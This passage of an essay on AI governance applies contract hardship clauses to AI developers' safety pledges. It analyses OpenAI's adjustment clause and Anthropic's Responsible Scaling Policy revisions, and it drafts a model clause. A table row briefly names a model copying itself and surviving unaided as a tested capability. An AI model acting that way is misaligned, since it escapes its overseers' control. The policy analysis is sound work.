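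UNIDROIT's comment also concerns only automatic clauses. An index leaves neither party any choice, whereas a clause that lets the promisor decide when to change its own promise leaves it a great deal. A discretionary clause therefore needs more safeguards. It should settle seven things:

- the trigger, meaning the events that allow a change
- the proof, and who has to supply it
- how much notice the promisor gives
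- what the promisor does in the meantime
- how far the change may go
- who decides
- when the original terms return

Leaving out even one rule for adaptation can make the others useless. OpenAI's Charter, for example, gave a reason for publishing less but no limit on how much less.

### The ICC's clauses as a model

The hardship clause that the ICC (2020) drafted for international traders is a good starting point. UNIDROIT (2020) traces it to the hardship articles of the Principles. It begins with the duty to perform even when performance has become more onerous than anyone could have anticipated. A party that wants relief must prove that:

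- performance has become "excessively onerous" because of an event beyond its reasonable control
- nobody could reasonably have expected it to take the event into account when it signed
- it could not reasonably have avoided or overcome the event or its consequences

Both parties must then negotiate, within a reasonable time, terms that would overcome those consequences. If they fail, the outcome depends on which of three options they chose when they signed the contract.

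| Option | What happens if the talks fail |
|---|---|
| 3A | The party that invoked the clause may terminate the contract. It may not ask a judge or arbitrator to adapt it unless the other party agrees. |
| 3B | Either party may ask a judge or arbitrator to adapt the contract, so as to restore its equilibrium, or to terminate it. |
| 3C | Either party may ask a judge or arbitrator to terminate the contract. |

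According to the law firm Erdem & Erdem, the drafters of the ICC's 2003 hardship clause left out adaptation partly because they feared that a judge would impose terms neither party wanted. The ICC added it in 2020 because the working group thought the prospect of outside intervention could encourage the parties to agree on terms themselves. The ICC also suggests that a judge invite both parties to submit proposals and use these as a starting point. This partly answers the objection that judges are poor business planners, since the judge can work from terms drawn up by someone in the business.

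Option 3A would be a poor choice for a public pledge. The organisation could end its promise by its own declaration, and the other party could only challenge the termination afterwards, but members of the public often have no right to sue. Under Option 3C, an outside decision-maker can end the promise but not adapt it. Only Option 3B could allow a pledge to be adapted when one side objects, and a public pledge would have to name the outside decision-maker in advance.

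The hardship clause has no rules on late notice or on the return of the original terms, but the force majeure clause in the same document has both. A party must give notice of the impediment without delay, and if the notice is late, relief starts only when it arrives. The party must also take all reasonable measures to limit the impediment's effect on its performance. If the impediment is temporary, relief lasts only as long as the impediment does, and the party must give notice as soon as it ends.

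Either party may also terminate once an impediment has lasted more than 120 days, unless they have agreed otherwise. That suits a buyer who needs to find another supplier. The public usually cannot replace the promisor, so a public pledge should use a fixed period like this to require a review rather than allow termination.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a clause of this type. The Framework is a voluntary policy on AI models that could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the "Critical"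 threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development and promises to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

The adjustment clause applies when another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
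- It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

In OpenAI's public summary, the trigger was a rival's release of a high-risk system. The Framework itself also covers systems a rival has developed but not released, which outsiders would find much harder to check.

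OpenAI's reason is that a reckless rival could raise the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's precautions would achieve less. This is an unusual ground for relief in hardship law, where the party seeking relief complains that its costs have risen or that it is receiving less than it bargained for. Here the public would be receiving less, because OpenAI's safeguards would not protect it as well. The public might sensibly agree to give up a precaution that had become useless, but that does not make OpenAI the right party to agree on its behalf.

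On paper, the clause handles the trigger and proof well, because the event is specific and outside OpenAI's control, and OpenAI has to confirm it before acting. The clause also leaves protections in other areas unchanged, so a rival's careless handling of cybersecurity would not justify weaker protection against biological weapons. Cost alone would not let OpenAI invoke the clause, including the cost of its new monitoring system, which OpenAI estimated in August 2026 used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

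The limit on the change is weaker than it looks, because the minimum depends on how protective the rival's safeguards are. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts to misuse a model and a rival's stop 50. Safeguards that stop 51 would still be more protective than the rival's, so only OpenAI's own assessment of the overall risk would prevent so large a reduction. That assessment also covers only one company at a time. If five companies each relaxed their safeguards because doing so would raise the overall risk by only 2 per cent, together they would raise it by about 10 per cent.

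OpenAI makes every decision itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, the company's leadership decides, and the board's safety committee oversees the decision. OpenAI could announce an adjustment on the day it took effect. The clause does not require OpenAI to restore the old safeguards if the rival later improves its own.

OpenAI could also bypass the clause. When the advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that rivals' models already pose. The Framework attaches none of the four conditions to that judgment, so the group could accept weaker safeguards because of a careless rival without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

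Fortune (2025) reported that the adjustment clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post from the same period, concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it left questions about the level of assurance open. OpenAI can fairly answer that it attached conditions to the clause and promised to stay ahead of the rival. But the post identifies the deeper problem. An adjustment clause protects the public only if the ordinary standard is firm enough for people to notice a departure from it.

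Using the clause would adapt OpenAI's promise, because some safeguards would remain in every case. The same revision ended another promise by removing persuasion, the risk that its models could manipulate people's beliefs, from the categories OpenAI tracks under the Framework. OpenAI said that this risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and that much of it needed society-wide solutions. It pointed instead to its rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and to its investigations of misuse. Those rules cover what customers do with a model and do not replace a promise to test the model before releasing it.

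### The Framework after Astra

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the Framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. It had not done so by 7 August 2026, when it determined that its Astra model might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, described the update as forthcoming, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Framework. When OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 version, so the adjustment clause remained part of its policy.

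OpenAI did slow down. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also stopped many other research tasks and let each resume only after checking that it was safe.

Some work on Astra continued under OpenAI's strictest security rules. Whether this kept the promise to halt depends on whether those rules met the Critical standard that the Framework required OpenAI to specify, and the Framework gives nobody outside the company the job of deciding that. The way OpenAI restarted its research is a better precedent, because it tied the end of each pause to a security requirement instead of a general feeling that the danger had passed.

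### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, as models' capabilities became more dangerous. As PC Gamer quotes it, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress outruns its ability to follow the safety procedures. The promise included a rule for resuming training once the safeguards were ready.

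Anthropic has since revised the policy many times. The table lists the changes most relevant here, as Anthropic describes them in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and on its page recording earlier versions (Anthropic, 2026).

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason | Adapted or ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Up to six months between full assessments, instead of three | The shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones | Adapted |
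| 2.0, October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided leads to more tests, not automatically to stricter safeguards | At the level first chosen, this ability did not call for stricter safeguards | Adapted |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels | Ended, and replaced by a promise to review every threshold at each upgrade |
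| 2.2, May 2025 | One security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and they would add little to the risks in question | Adapted |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general commitment to pause | A company that paused alone could leave the least careful developers setting the pace | Ended, except in two situations |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A narrower definition of the threshold for automated AI research | The threshold should capture accelerating progress, not progress that is steady or slowing | Adapted |

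Anthropic changed the testing interval after a small breach. It disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. A three-day delay does not justify doubling the interval, but Anthropic also argued that the extra time would produce better tests. It kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so the change preserved the promise's purpose.

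Version 3.0 went much further. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, calls it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following the recommendations if others don't. Anthropic argues that this is a collective action problem, because society faces the total risk from all developers, and a careful company that stopped while others carried on would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

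That is a good argument for an exception, but it doesn't support removing the rule. Anthropic concedes in the current text that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". A party in a contract case cannot get relief for a hardship that is merely likely. Anthropic could have kept its commitment and added that it would lapse if a pause left reckless rivals ahead. Its 2024 policy already had a similar footnote, under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Under UNIDROIT's rule, a clause that already covered the event would have left little room to ask for more.

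### What remains of the pause

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, retains two commitments to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may stop delaying if it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

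Neither commitment applies when several companies are level and one of them is careless, or when Anthropic cannot tell how careful its competitors are. The second case is likely to be common, since companies keep much of this information secret. Under the ICC's clause, a party that wants to escape its promise must prove that circumstances have changed. Anthropic has reversed this burden of proof, so its promise to delay applies only if somebody first establishes favourable circumstances. When the evidence is unclear, a commitment like the one from 2023 would keep the pause in place, but the current policy would not.

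In other respects the new policy is stronger than OpenAI's. Anthropic promises that, whatever its rivals do, it will maintain specific protections for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to risks that others already create, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it did to encourage regulation. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to protect the company's mission, must both approve the report.

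These reports are the main thing the public received in place of the pause commitment. They are valuable because outsiders can dispute an argument only if it is published. But disclosing a risk is different from promising to stop creating it. The reports make up for the lost commitment only if readers can make Anthropic act on them, and the chief executive and one other officer normally have the final say.

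In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now think no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and it writes in the policy that it would "strongly consider" doing so. This does not answer the criticism. A company can pause without a policy, and the earlier promise was valuable because it limited Anthropic's freedom to carry on.

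It is fair to say that Anthropic broke the general commitment, although it had always described the policy as voluntary and open to revision. Its board may change the policy after consulting the Trust, and the company need not publish a new version until the day it takes effect. People have little reason to rely on a promise that the promisor can change without advance notice, however carefully it records the changes.

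How much a pause sets a company back also depends on how long it lasts. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 suggests that a leading company can withstand a short one, though the evidence is limited because OpenAI had just had a serious incident and kept some of its research going. Still, Anthropic could have promised to pause for a fixed period in every case and to extend the pause only if its rivals were also being careful. That would have been closer to the original pledge than having no general commitment.

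### A model clause for a public pledge

The clause below follows OpenAI in treating relief as an exception to the original promise. It takes the fixed minimum from Anthropic, the burden of proof and the return to the original terms from the ICC, and the outside decision-maker from option 3B. Its schedule would list the qualifying events and the minimum. For a promise to pause, a qualifying event might be a rival releasing an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and the minimum might be a list of protections the company will never remove.

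Choosing the reviewer would be the hardest part. Anthropic's rules for the outside experts who review its risk reports are a useful guide. Those experts may have no financial interest in the company, and their income should not depend entirely on companies like it. The time limits are a compromise. Waiting 60 days could hurt the organisation in a fast market, but a shorter period would leave the reviewer little chance to test its evidence. The organisation would also need to put the clause in a document with legal force, such as its charter or an agreement with an attorney general, because otherwise it could delete the clause along with the pledge.

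1. The organisation may weaken this pledge only if an event in the schedule, which it did not cause and could not reasonably overcome, has made the pledge excessively onerous or defeated its purpose.
2. The organisation must prove the event and its effects to the reviewer named in the schedule.
3. It must publish its request, its evidence and its proposed wording without delay, and allow the public 30 days to respond. It may withhold from publication only what the law or public safety requires, and must show that material to the reviewer.
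4. It must keep the original pledge until the reviewer decides. It may take stronger precautions at any time.
5. The reviewer may approve only the smallest change that removes the burden, and may not go below the minimum in the schedule. If the reviewer does not approve a change within 60 days of the request, the original pledge stands.
6. Each change ends when the event ends, and after six months at the latest. The organisation must report the end of the event at once. It may ask for a renewal only with new evidence.
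7. The organisation may change this clause or its schedule only with the reviewer's consent, after the same public notice.
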